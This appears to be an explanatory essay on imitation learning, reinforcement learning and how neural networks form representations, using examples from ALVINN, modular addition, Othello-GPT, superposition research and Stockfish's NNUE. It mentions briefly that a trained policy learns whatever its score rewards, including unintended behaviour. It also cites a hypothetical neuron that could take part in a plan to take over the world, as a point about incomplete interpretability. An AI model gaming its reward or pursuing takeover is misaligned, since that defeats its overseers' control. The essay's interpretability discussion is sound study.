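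This argument does not require querying anyone, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that one policy is used at every step. If each step needed its own, the number of candidates would multiply with every step and a factor of T would return. The second, that some candidate matches the demonstrator exactly, often fails. A weighted sum of pixel colours almost certainly cannot steer a kart exactly as a person does, which may be why extra laps did not help. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) considers learners that may be unable to match the expert, for example at walking a tightrope, and proves that they gain from practising in a wider set of situations than the expert's own.

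### Text as a demonstration

Language models are first trained by behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. In "Paris is the capital of France", the situation "Paris is the capital of" is paired with the action "France". Training raises the sum of log π(next token | text so far), the same objective as for steering. Existing text supplies a demonstration at every token, so nobody has to record demonstrations specially.

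The model does not always have the information the demonstrator had. A camera records roughly the same road the driver sees, but a reporter's next word may depend on a phone call that appears nowhere in the article. A model trained on such articles can only learn which words tend to follow, given what is on the page.

Compounding carries over, because during training the preceding text is always a person's, while in use it is increasingly the model's own. Ross and colleagues cite an example of this kind from a 2006 workshop paper by Kääriäinen. Picture a string of yes-or-no answers in which each depends on the one before, so that a mistake reverses all later answers until another mistake reverses them back. The expected number of wrong answers is

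> T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to about 29, although the model gets only one in a hundred answers wrong when the preceding answer is correct.

Mistakes usually do less damage in real sequences. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time. Judging each letter alone, it got 82% right. When it was also given the previous letter, which was always correct during training, it got 83.6%. Training with DAgger on its own previous guesses raised this to 85.5%. A wrong guess hurt its reading of the next letter somewhat, but the program could still use the picture of that letter to correct the error.

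In *reinforcement learning*, which developers apply to language models after this first stage, the training examples come from the policy's own actions. After the policy acts, it receives a score called a *reward*, and training multiplies the slope of the log-probability of that action by the reward. For example, when the steering policy has w = 0.55 and the car is 20 centimetres left of centre, the policy steers left one time in four. If it steers left and the reward is −1, the slope for that action is −0.75 × 2 = −1.5, and multiplying by the reward gives +1.5. A step size of 0.5 then raises w to 1.30. The policy now steers right with probability 0.93, although no demonstrator ever showed it the right action.

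If seven in ten drivers steered right in a given situation, cloning trains the policy to steer right with probability 0.7. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of whichever action scores better, so the system can surpass its demonstrators. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains on situations the policy itself reaches, but it uses a score where DAgger uses the demonstrator's answer.

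A score carries less information than an answer, though. When there are only two possible actions, a penalty for one shows that the other is correct, but when there are tens of thousands of possible tokens, a penalty rules out only one. A model that had never been trained to imitate text would therefore very rarely produce a good paragraph to reward. The policy also learns whatever the score rewards, including behavior its designers did not intend.

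### What the examples leave open

Suppose the steering policy receives a second input, an offset estimated from the strip of grass beside the road, in addition to the offset measured from the lane lines. Its score is now w₁ × (lines) + w₂ × (grass). As long as grass runs along the whole training stretch, the two inputs are equal. Every pair of weights that adds up to 0.55, such as 0.55 and 0, 0 and 0.55, or 0.275 each, then gives identical probabilities on every demonstration. We could not tell these policies apart by collecting more demonstrations on that stretch.

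Suppose a guardrail hides the grass, so the grass input reads −2 when the car is at +2. The policy that uses only the lines still steers right with probability 0.75, the one that uses only the grass does so with probability 0.25, and the one split evenly between them does so with probability 0.5. The examples do not determine which of many policies training will produce, a problem called *underspecification*. Networks can even reach the same answers by different algorithms. *Causal confusion* is the case in which the policy depends on something that merely accompanied the right action, as the grass did here.

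This happened to ALVINN, a steering network that Pomerleau trained on less than two miles of highway with a grassy strip along the left. The grass appeared as a dark triangle in the corner of the image, and the triangle grew as the van drifted toward the grass, so its size was a good guide to steering. The network put large weights on the upper corners and largely ignored the centre of the image, where the lane was. On 32 test images with a guardrail where the grass had been, its steering error was more than double its average over all 180 test images. Pomerleau concluded that the network would have driven off the road and crashed if it had been driving that stretch on its own.

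Adding random speckle to the training images, a standard way to keep a network from relying on chance patterns in its data, made things worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. Pomerleau solved the problem by recolouring or inserting whole patches, mostly towards the upper corners of the images, on three out of four presentations. Trained on the same sequence of images with these changes, the network steered about as well past guardrails as elsewhere. The changes added Pomerleau's own knowledge that scenery changes while lane lines stay put, which the recordings did not contain.

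Misleading cues can also come from the training method. When Pomerleau first shifted images sideways, the software filled the uncovered strip by smearing nearby pixels across it, and the length of the smear showed how far the image had moved. The network learned to steer by the smear, which does not exist on a real road. A more realistic fill cut the steering error on real images by 37%. The 1989 network also had an input for the road's previous brightness, which almost always matched the brightness the network had to output. Pomerleau set that input at random early in training to stop the network from copying it.

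Current robots show the same weaknesses. In *Encore*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a policy trained on about five recordings of a task, without extra synthetic data, fails as soon as it leaves the demonstrated path. They also cite results from LIBERO-PRO, a test of simulated robot arms that moves the objects around or rewrites the instruction. Two networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements, OpenVLA and π0, scored zero. These scores show that what the networks had learned did not carry over to the changed tasks, but they don't show which cue the networks had depended on.

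The problem lies partly in the recordings, so better models don't remove it. Kang and colleagues had a language-model agent write a robot's policy as a program, based on demonstrations. At tic-tac-toe, the agent given the full recordings did worse than one given only still images from them, because it kept the demonstrator's pauses between turns and its robot ran out of time.

A recording also leaves out what the demonstrator would have done if things had gone differently. *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a soccer tactic in which a player lures a defender away from a teammate, then passes to that teammate. The movements alone do not show what the player would do if the defender stayed put. Kim and colleagues therefore have people talk while they demonstrate, and in their example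 the player says to shoot if the defender goes after the teammate instead.

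## How a network forms its own representations

ALVINN's hidden units came to detect roads and road edges because doing so helped the network steer. Training only adjusted each unit's weights to reduce the error at the output.

### How a hidden unit gets its job

Suppose the simple steering policy has two hidden units, A and B, between the car's offset x and the decision. Each unit multiplies x by its own incoming weight, which starts at 0.5, and passes the result on if it is positive. The policy computes a score, 0.4 times A's activation minus 0.4 times B's, and steers right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). When the car is 20 centimetres left of centre, x is 2 and both activations are 1. The score is therefore 0, so the policy steers right half the time.

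In the recorded frame the driver steered right. Backpropagation starts at the output, where the slope of the log-probability with respect to the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It multiplies this slope by each unit's outgoing weight, which gives +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, so the driver's action would have been more probable if A had been more active and B less. Multiplying these slopes by x gives the slopes for the incoming weights, +0.4 and −0.4. A step size of 0.5 then moves A's incoming weight from 0.5 to 0.7 and B's from 0.5 to 0.3. On the same frame the activations are now 1.4 and 0.6, and the policy steers right with probability 0.58 even before training changes the outgoing weights.

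After one step, A responds more strongly than B to a car that is too far left. The two units began identical except for the sign of their outgoing weights, and in a real network those starting signs are random. If the signs had been reversed, B would have become the more sensitive unit. Deeper networks repeat the multiplication layer by layer. For each example, every unit receives only a number for how much more or less active it should have been, not a description of what to detect.

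### Hinton's family trees

Geoffrey Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) showed that this process can find concepts a person would recognise. Hinton drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The trees contain 104 facts of the form "Victoria's father is Christopher". The network received a person and a relationship and had to produce the other person.

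Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, which was either on or off. This code made Victoria no more similar to her brother than to a stranger in the Italian family. But the 24 units fed into a layer of six, so the network had to represent each person with six numbers.

Hinton trained it on 100 of the facts, 1,500 times each, and then looked at the weights into those six units. One unit separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. None of this was in the input. The network learned these features because they make the task easier. Once it encodes generation as a number, "father" can mean roughly "one generation up" for everybody. Since most of the units ignored nationality, a fact about an Italian also helped the network learn about the corresponding English person. The network correctly completed most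 of the four facts Hinton had held back, where a random guess would be right about one time in 24.

Hinton could name these units because he had drawn the trees himself and knew which concepts would be useful.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest case of researchers working out a representation they had not expected is *modular addition*, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information that 5 comes after 4. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

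The network places each number on a circle, as a clock face does, and turns addition into rotation. If the full circle stands for 113 steps, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w is one 113th of a full turn. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

> cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
>
> sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

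On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Five is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

The network gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct. On a circle with 113 positions, however, the number next to the correct answer scores 0.998, almost the same. The network widens this gap by using several circles and moving around each at a different speed. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles, on which adding 1 moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

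To check their account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, which reduced its performance to chance. Removing all the others, about 95% of the total, slightly improved it.

Before it learned this method, the network memorised the training sums, within about 1,400 passes through the data, but still failed on the rest. Much later its accuracy on unseen sums rose abruptly, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circles during training and found that they had been forming gradually for some 8,000 passes while the test results barely changed. Accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers. This happened because of *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, and a table of nearly 4,000 memorised sums needs larger weights than a few circles do.

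Which circles appear depends partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies simpler two-layer networks and attributes the outcome to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others. Units A and B showed the same effect on a smaller scale.

### The clock and the pizza

The same examples can also produce a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas trained transformers on modular addition while varying their *attention*, the part that lets one position in a sequence draw on others. Networks with ordinary attention learned the method above, which the researchers named the clock, while networks whose attention was held constant learned a different one.

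These networks also put the numbers on a circle, but they average the two points instead of multiplying cosines and sines. On the 12-hour clock, the average of nine and five lies halfway between the centre and seven o'clock, and seven doubled is fourteen, which is two. The average of one and one lies at one o'clock, and one doubled is also two. Every pair of hours that adds up to two has its average on the straight line from one o'clock through the centre to seven o'clock, so the network has to identify which line the point is on to find the sum. Opposite slices of the disc share an answer, which is why the method is called the pizza.

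The pizza method works poorly when the two numbers sit opposite each other. Ten and four, for example, also add up to two, but their average is the centre of the disc, where all the lines cross. With 113 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network has to rely on its other circles for those. So a pizza network is less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite, while a clock network's confidence does not depend on how far apart they are. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. Some networks used several imperfect versions of the pizza method at the same time.

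A test that checked only the sums would have passed both kinds, just as the steering policy that watched the lane lines and the one that watched the grass agreed on every recorded frame. How much the difference matters depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that on modular addition, one-layer networks without attention use every available frequency (56 with 113 numbers), while one-layer transformers use far fewer. But it argues that all of them carry out the same, more abstract algorithm.

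### A board the network never sees

A network learning Othello can discover the board, much as one learning modular addition can discover a formula. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 grid, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was written as a list of the squares played, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

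The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games could not explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the team removed every game that began with one particular opening move from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a *probe*, a small separate network trained to read a property off another network's activations. Their probe determined whether each square was empty, black or white with 1.7% error, compared with about 26% on the activations of an untrained network.

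A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also changed the network's internal representation of the board. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, which is strong evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

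Li's probe had to be a network with its own hidden layer. A simpler probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, got more than a fifth of the squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found out why later in 2023. Li's team had trained its probes to classify discs as black or white, but Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so it represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. When the discs are labelled that way, the simple probe works almost perfectly.

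*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found that the network computes the state of the board using many neurons that act as narrow local rules. One such rule is that if a player has just played a certain square and the two squares beside it are occupied, those two now belong to that player. Together, many such rules produce a nearly correct board.

### Taxi routes and orbits

Such a patchwork may fail where there were few training examples. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues generated turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of 12.6 million New York taxi rides, then trained transformers to continue the directions. The networks did well on the usual measures of whether they had learned Manhattan's street map. Nearly every turn they proposed was legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection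 from their activations.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated places consistently. If two routes toward the same destination reach the same intersection, the valid ways to continue are the same, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes did so for only about one in ten such pairs of routes. The street map the team reconstructed from this network's directions contained streets that do not exist, some running over others at impossible angles.

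This made little difference until the team forced detours at 1% of the turns, which cut the share of trips that legally reached their destination from nearly all to about two thirds.

A network trained on random walks through the city passed the test about half the time and coped with detours much better than one trained on shortest routes. Random walks reach parts of the map that shortest routes skip. Similarly, a network trained on random Othello games had a coherent representation of the board by these tests, while one trained on championship games did not. ALVINN's recordings of good driving also left out the situations that good drivers avoid.

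In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The team then *fine-tuned* it (trained it further on a small set of examples) to predict the force acting on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Instead of this law, a formula-finding program fitted to the network's predictions returned a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

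The network had not organised what it had learned around forces, and the task did not require it to. A planet's path is close to an ellipse, and someone who can extend an ellipse can predict where the planet will be next month without knowing about gravity, as Kepler did before Newton was born. Good predictions are therefore not enough to infer that a network contains the law a physicist would use. The finding is weaker evidence about networks trained on many tasks for which forces matter.

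### More features than neurons

Hinton's six units each encoded something different, but reading a single square from Othello-GPT took a weighted sum over many units. Researchers call a property of the input that a network represents a *feature*, and their usual working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. People often call the units *neurons*. With two neurons, the activations are a point on a plane, and a feature is an arrow on that plane.

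Two arrows at right angles do not interfere with each other, but a plane has room for only two such arrows. A network has a similar limit if it uses one neuron per concept. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a network with a thousand neurons could then have at most a thousand concepts, far too few if recognising a dog also takes a concept for "dog's face". In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

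*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, showed superposition in a network small enough to draw. The input x is a list of feature strengths, each zero most of the time. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

> x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W holds one arrow for each feature, and Wx adds up the arrows of the features that are present. Multiplying by Wᵀ compares that sum with each arrow, b shifts the results, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

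With five features and two dimensions, training on rarely occurring features arranges the arrows as a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which for neighbours is 0.31. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, and each b is −0.31, the network rebuilds the list like this:

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Overlap | After adding b and applying ReLU |
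| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

The false signals vanish, and the true one survives at reduced strength. (Training can lengthen the arrows to make up some of the loss.)

The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are both present. Feature 1 gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which becomes zero, and the same happens to feature 3. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so the only feature in the output is one that was absent from the input.

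If each of five features is present 5% of the time, two or more coincide in only 2.3% of inputs, so storing all five with occasional errors works better than storing only two accurately. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide in 81% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that the network kept only the two most important features when all five were common, and stored four and then five as they became rarer.

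The pentagon also makes the individual neurons hard to read. If feature 1's arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron responds to all five features, with activation 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*. Researchers had found such neurons in real networks for years. Superposition seemed to explain them, and much of the field turned to training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

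Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and notes that the methods used to separate features can recover readable ones even where there is no superposition. A neuron may also represent a single concept that the observer doesn't know, as an example in the comments under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* illustrates. Suppose a neuron tracks entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Someone unfamiliar with entropy sees the neuron respond to warmth and to the mixing of two gases, and concludes that it has two unrelated jobs.

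### The cat-and-car neuron

Something similar may have happened with the most famous polysemantic neuron. It is part of InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, and responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata helped popularize it in a 2020 paper with Olah and others. In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the claim that it is polysemantic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, and said it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

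Cammarata proposes *recursive generalisation* as an alternative to superposition. A neuron first learns to detect one pattern during training, then adds related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final mixture looks odd on its own, but watching the neuron develop shows how each pattern led to the next.

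The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is at work, a network that is too small should pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, and he reports that the small ones had coarser concepts instead. For example, one neuron in a small network covers many kinds of car, while a larger network has a neuron for each kind. He also attributes much of the confusion to the old architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were readable, but 99–100% are with later architectural improvements and no change in size or training data.

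Cammarata's figures for language models are rougher. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts the two ends, or *poles*, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations, the depth of the layer, and what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on sea voyages in general and on steam engines. He says he gave a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. His tool also wrongly judged some of the Titanic neuron's activations unrelated, because it looked only at the preceding text when the neuron was anticipating the word "boat".

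The comparison with earlier work also needs care. In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. Much of the change therefore comes from better tools. But the standard for calling a neuron interpretable has changed too, and thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable.

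Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The complaint has merit, because someone determined to find a connection can find one in almost any mixture. A fairer test is whether a written description of a neuron predicts how it will respond to new text.

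Goodfire ran such tests for the companion paper in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron in another Qwen model. Using only the description, a second model could tell a passage on which the neuron fires from random text 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted, word by word, from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered recoverable.

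Tigges and colleagues also found that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. Removing the weakest 92% of activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They conclude that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role, but that some are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado occasionally has a different role, related to tornadoes.

Researchers outside Goodfire have found much the same mixture. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated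 concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also deals mostly with neurons that have one meaning, but it describes an exception in Google's Gemma 3 4B. To translate the Russian word for "red", the model uses three neurons with mixed meanings rather than a single neuron for red. A second network trained to recombine the neurons did find clean "red" features.

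So the old belief that most neurons are hopeless mixtures looks wrong for current models. Nanda's other objection is harder to answer. Explaining some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee that the explanation is complete. His example, as Hindustan Times reports it, is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even accurate descriptions of single neurons would miss this. Similarly, in a network that does modular addition, each neuron follows a simple wave, and nobody could tell from one wave that the network adds.

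### One skull, two networks

Being able to read individual neurons also doesn't show how well the whole network is organised. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked and letting the site mutate them. One of these pictures was a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull by the usual method of reducing its error on each pixel.

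The two networks produce almost identical images but represent them differently. The Picbreeder network computes the face's symmetry early on and uses it for both halves. Changing one of its weights can open the skull's mouth or make it wink while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, changing one weight tends to warp the whole picture in ways that have no name. Kumar and colleagues call its representation *fractured*, because it computes the same thing several times in unconnected places, and *entangled*, because it mixes together things that ought to vary separately.

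The proposed explanation is that the networks were produced in different ways. The Picbreeder visitors didn't set out to make a skull. They kept whatever looked interesting, and a symmetrical blob that could turn into many things was a good starting point for later images. Ordinary training optimizes directly for the target, and nothing in the process favors a tidy route to it.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models' representations are disordered in the same way, which would make the models worse at generalising and at learning new things. Their evidence is thin because their networks are tiny and each learned a single image. A model trained on millions of varied examples has much more to gain from reusing its parts, as Hinton's network did when it used one code for two families. Cammarata's readable image models also suggest that large models may be less disordered. But a neuron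 can be readable and still be one of several that do the same job separately, so counting readable neurons does not show whether a model reuses its parts.

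## What learned representations have made possible

MYCIN and NVIDIA's steering network did different jobs, so comparing them cannot show how much a system gains by learning from examples. Chess allows a cleaner comparison. In August 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine stronger than any human player, added a neural network that could replace one hand-written part of the program. They left the rest almost unchanged.

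### Changing one part of a chess engine

Stockfish chooses moves with a *search* and an *evaluation*. The search tries the available moves, the replies to each, and so on. The evaluation scores each position where the search stops. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best line.

Until 2020 the evaluation was a sum of terms that people had written. The code for the middle game, reproduced on a University of Vermont page, has roughly one line per chess concept, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure, mobility (how many squares the pieces can reach), threats, and the safety of the king. Most lines compute a term for White and subtract the same term for Black. Developers had been adding and tuning such terms since 2008. The work was slow, partly because much of a strong player's judgement is tacit. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022)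 points out how hard it is to turn "Nah you just don't play like that" into a formula.

The replacement, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its standard layout has one on-off input for every combination of the king's square, another piece's kind and colour, and that piece's square. That makes 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs, each with 256 weights leading into the next layer, about ten million in all. But a chessboard holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so nearly all inputs are off. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the 256 weights for its old square and adds the 256 for its new one, which is much faster than recomputing the sums from scratch.

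The developers then played the two evaluations against each other inside the same search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results. In 60,000 fast games the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a score of 63%. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, that is a difference of

> 400 × log₁₀(0.6304 / 0.3696) ≈ 93 points

A second match, with more time and eight processor threads, showed a gain of 89 points. The same change added about 100 points to a Chinese chess engine, according to *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024).

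Another measure of the gain is how much searching the network saves. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, varied the number of positions Stockfish could examine until it matched a fixed opponent. It needed about 81,000 positions per move with the network and about 4.1 million with the hand-written evaluation. (A later passage in their paper gives 1.4 million for the hand-written evaluation, which is still 17 times as many.) The network takes about twice as long over each position, so its advantage comes from judging positions better.

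The developers stopped improving the hand-written evaluation but kept it for positions where one side was far ahead and speed mattered more than accuracy. By July 2023 it added only about 2 Elo points, while its code made up roughly a quarter of the program. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* records their reasons for deleting it. Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without it. Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind the network by the time of its removal. The figure of about 90 is the better measure of what the switch gained, because only the network was improved in the three years between the switch and the removal.

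### Where the scores came from

The network first learned from scores produced by the hand-written evaluation it was going to replace. Desevac (2020), in *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)*, passes on instructions from Nodchip, the programmer who brought the network from shogi to Stockfish. Stockfish generated ten million positions and scored each one by searching eight half-moves ahead with that evaluation. The network started from random weights and learned to predict these scores without searching.

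A network can evaluate chess positions better than the formula that supplied its training scores. The formula is more accurate when applied eight half-moves later, once captures and threats have played out, and the network learns to produce that later score immediately. *Chess AI* (2021) therefore describes the network as a kind of search-depth multiplier. Stockfish can then use the network in its search to score new positions for the next round of training.

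In 2021, Stockfish's developers added a second teacher, Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger network that learned by playing against itself. They trained Stockfish 14's network on a mix of billions of positions scored by Leela and billions scored by Stockfish. Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network. Training one network on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. Chess concepts that people wrote down shaped the first network through its teacher, but they have much less influence on the current one.

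### What a player can no longer look up

For three years Stockfish contained both evaluations, and a command could display them together. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) preserves the output for one position in which Black is a pawn ahead. These are the hand-written middle-game terms, in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White:

| Term | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Mobility | +0.83 |
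| Space | +0.37 |
| King safety | −0.27 |
| Threats | −0.46 |
| Material | −0.73 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 |
| All other terms together | +0.01 |
| **Total** | **−1.03** |

(The total differs from the sum by 0.01 because of rounding.) The formula puts Black about a pawn ahead, and a player who disagrees can say which part they dispute. Perhaps the formula overstates the danger of Black's passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop.

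The network put *White* ahead by 1.54. Its score divides into only two parts, one for material, which favours Black, and one for everything else, which favours White by more. To help explain the score, the command also removes each piece in turn and records how the score changes. By that measure, White's queen is worth 12.4 pawns and Black's only 5.0. Black's pawn on the right-hand edge counts 1.17 in White's favour. Anyone looking at the board can guess that this is because the pawn stands between Black's own rook and the white king, but the guess might be wrong.

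A score of +1 from the chess engine Stockfish used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. Since Stockfish 15.1, released in 2022, it has meant a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent, because the neural network's scores had become much less tied to material.

Some players missed the old terms. In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one user wrote that grandmasters found it useful to compare the two evaluations, since the differences pointed them to interesting patterns. Researchers still use the old terms. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela's network with the terms from Stockfish 8, released in 2016, so that their results could be compared with earlier work that used that version. For each layer, they worked out which moves it would favour and how much those moves would raise or lower each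 named term. In the late layers, the favoured moves increasingly put king safety ahead of threats, and sometimes replaced a winning sacrifice that earlier layers had favoured.

The old hand-written evaluation was readable, but that did not make it more dependable. Fluri and colleagues swapped the colours in a position, which should leave the assessment unchanged. With 81,000 positions searched per move, the score shifted by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 25.0% of cases with the network and 25.8% with the hand-written evaluation. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns, which should also change nothing, caused such a shift in 7.5% of cases with the network and 25.9% with the hand-written evaluation. The hand-written version became more consistent than the network only when it could search far more positions.

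### Photographs and sentences

Image recognition switched to learned representations more abruptly. The leading methods before 2012 started from hand-designed features such as SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. SIFT divides a patch of the picture into 16 cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions in each cell, so it describes the patch with 128 numbers. A learned classifier then worked from a summary of these descriptions, so the old systems were already partly learned.

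In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses per photograph. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had 60 million weights and learned every step from pixels to category using 1.2 million labelled photographs. It missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, which used hand-designed features. The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on extra images, but five networks without the extra images still reached 16.4%. AlexNet's first layer learned to detect patches of colour, as well as edges in various directions, much like the brightness changes that Lowe had picked by hand, but its later layers had no hand-designed counterpart.

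By 2015 the error of the winning network in the ImageNet contest was 3.6%, below the 5.1% of a person who had practised on the same categories. The contest ended in 2017, and learned features are now the norm throughout the field. If Cammarata is right that individual neurons are easier to read in newer image networks than in older ones, greater accuracy has not necessarily made networks harder to read.

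Google's 2016 change of translation system is a less clean comparison, because the old system also learned from examples. It used *phrase-based translation*, which builds a table of short phrases and their likely translations from texts that exist in both languages. To translate a sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, looks them up, reorders them and scores the candidate translations. People designed these steps and the quantities in the score, but the table's entries came from data. A person could open the table and see why a phrase was translated as it was.

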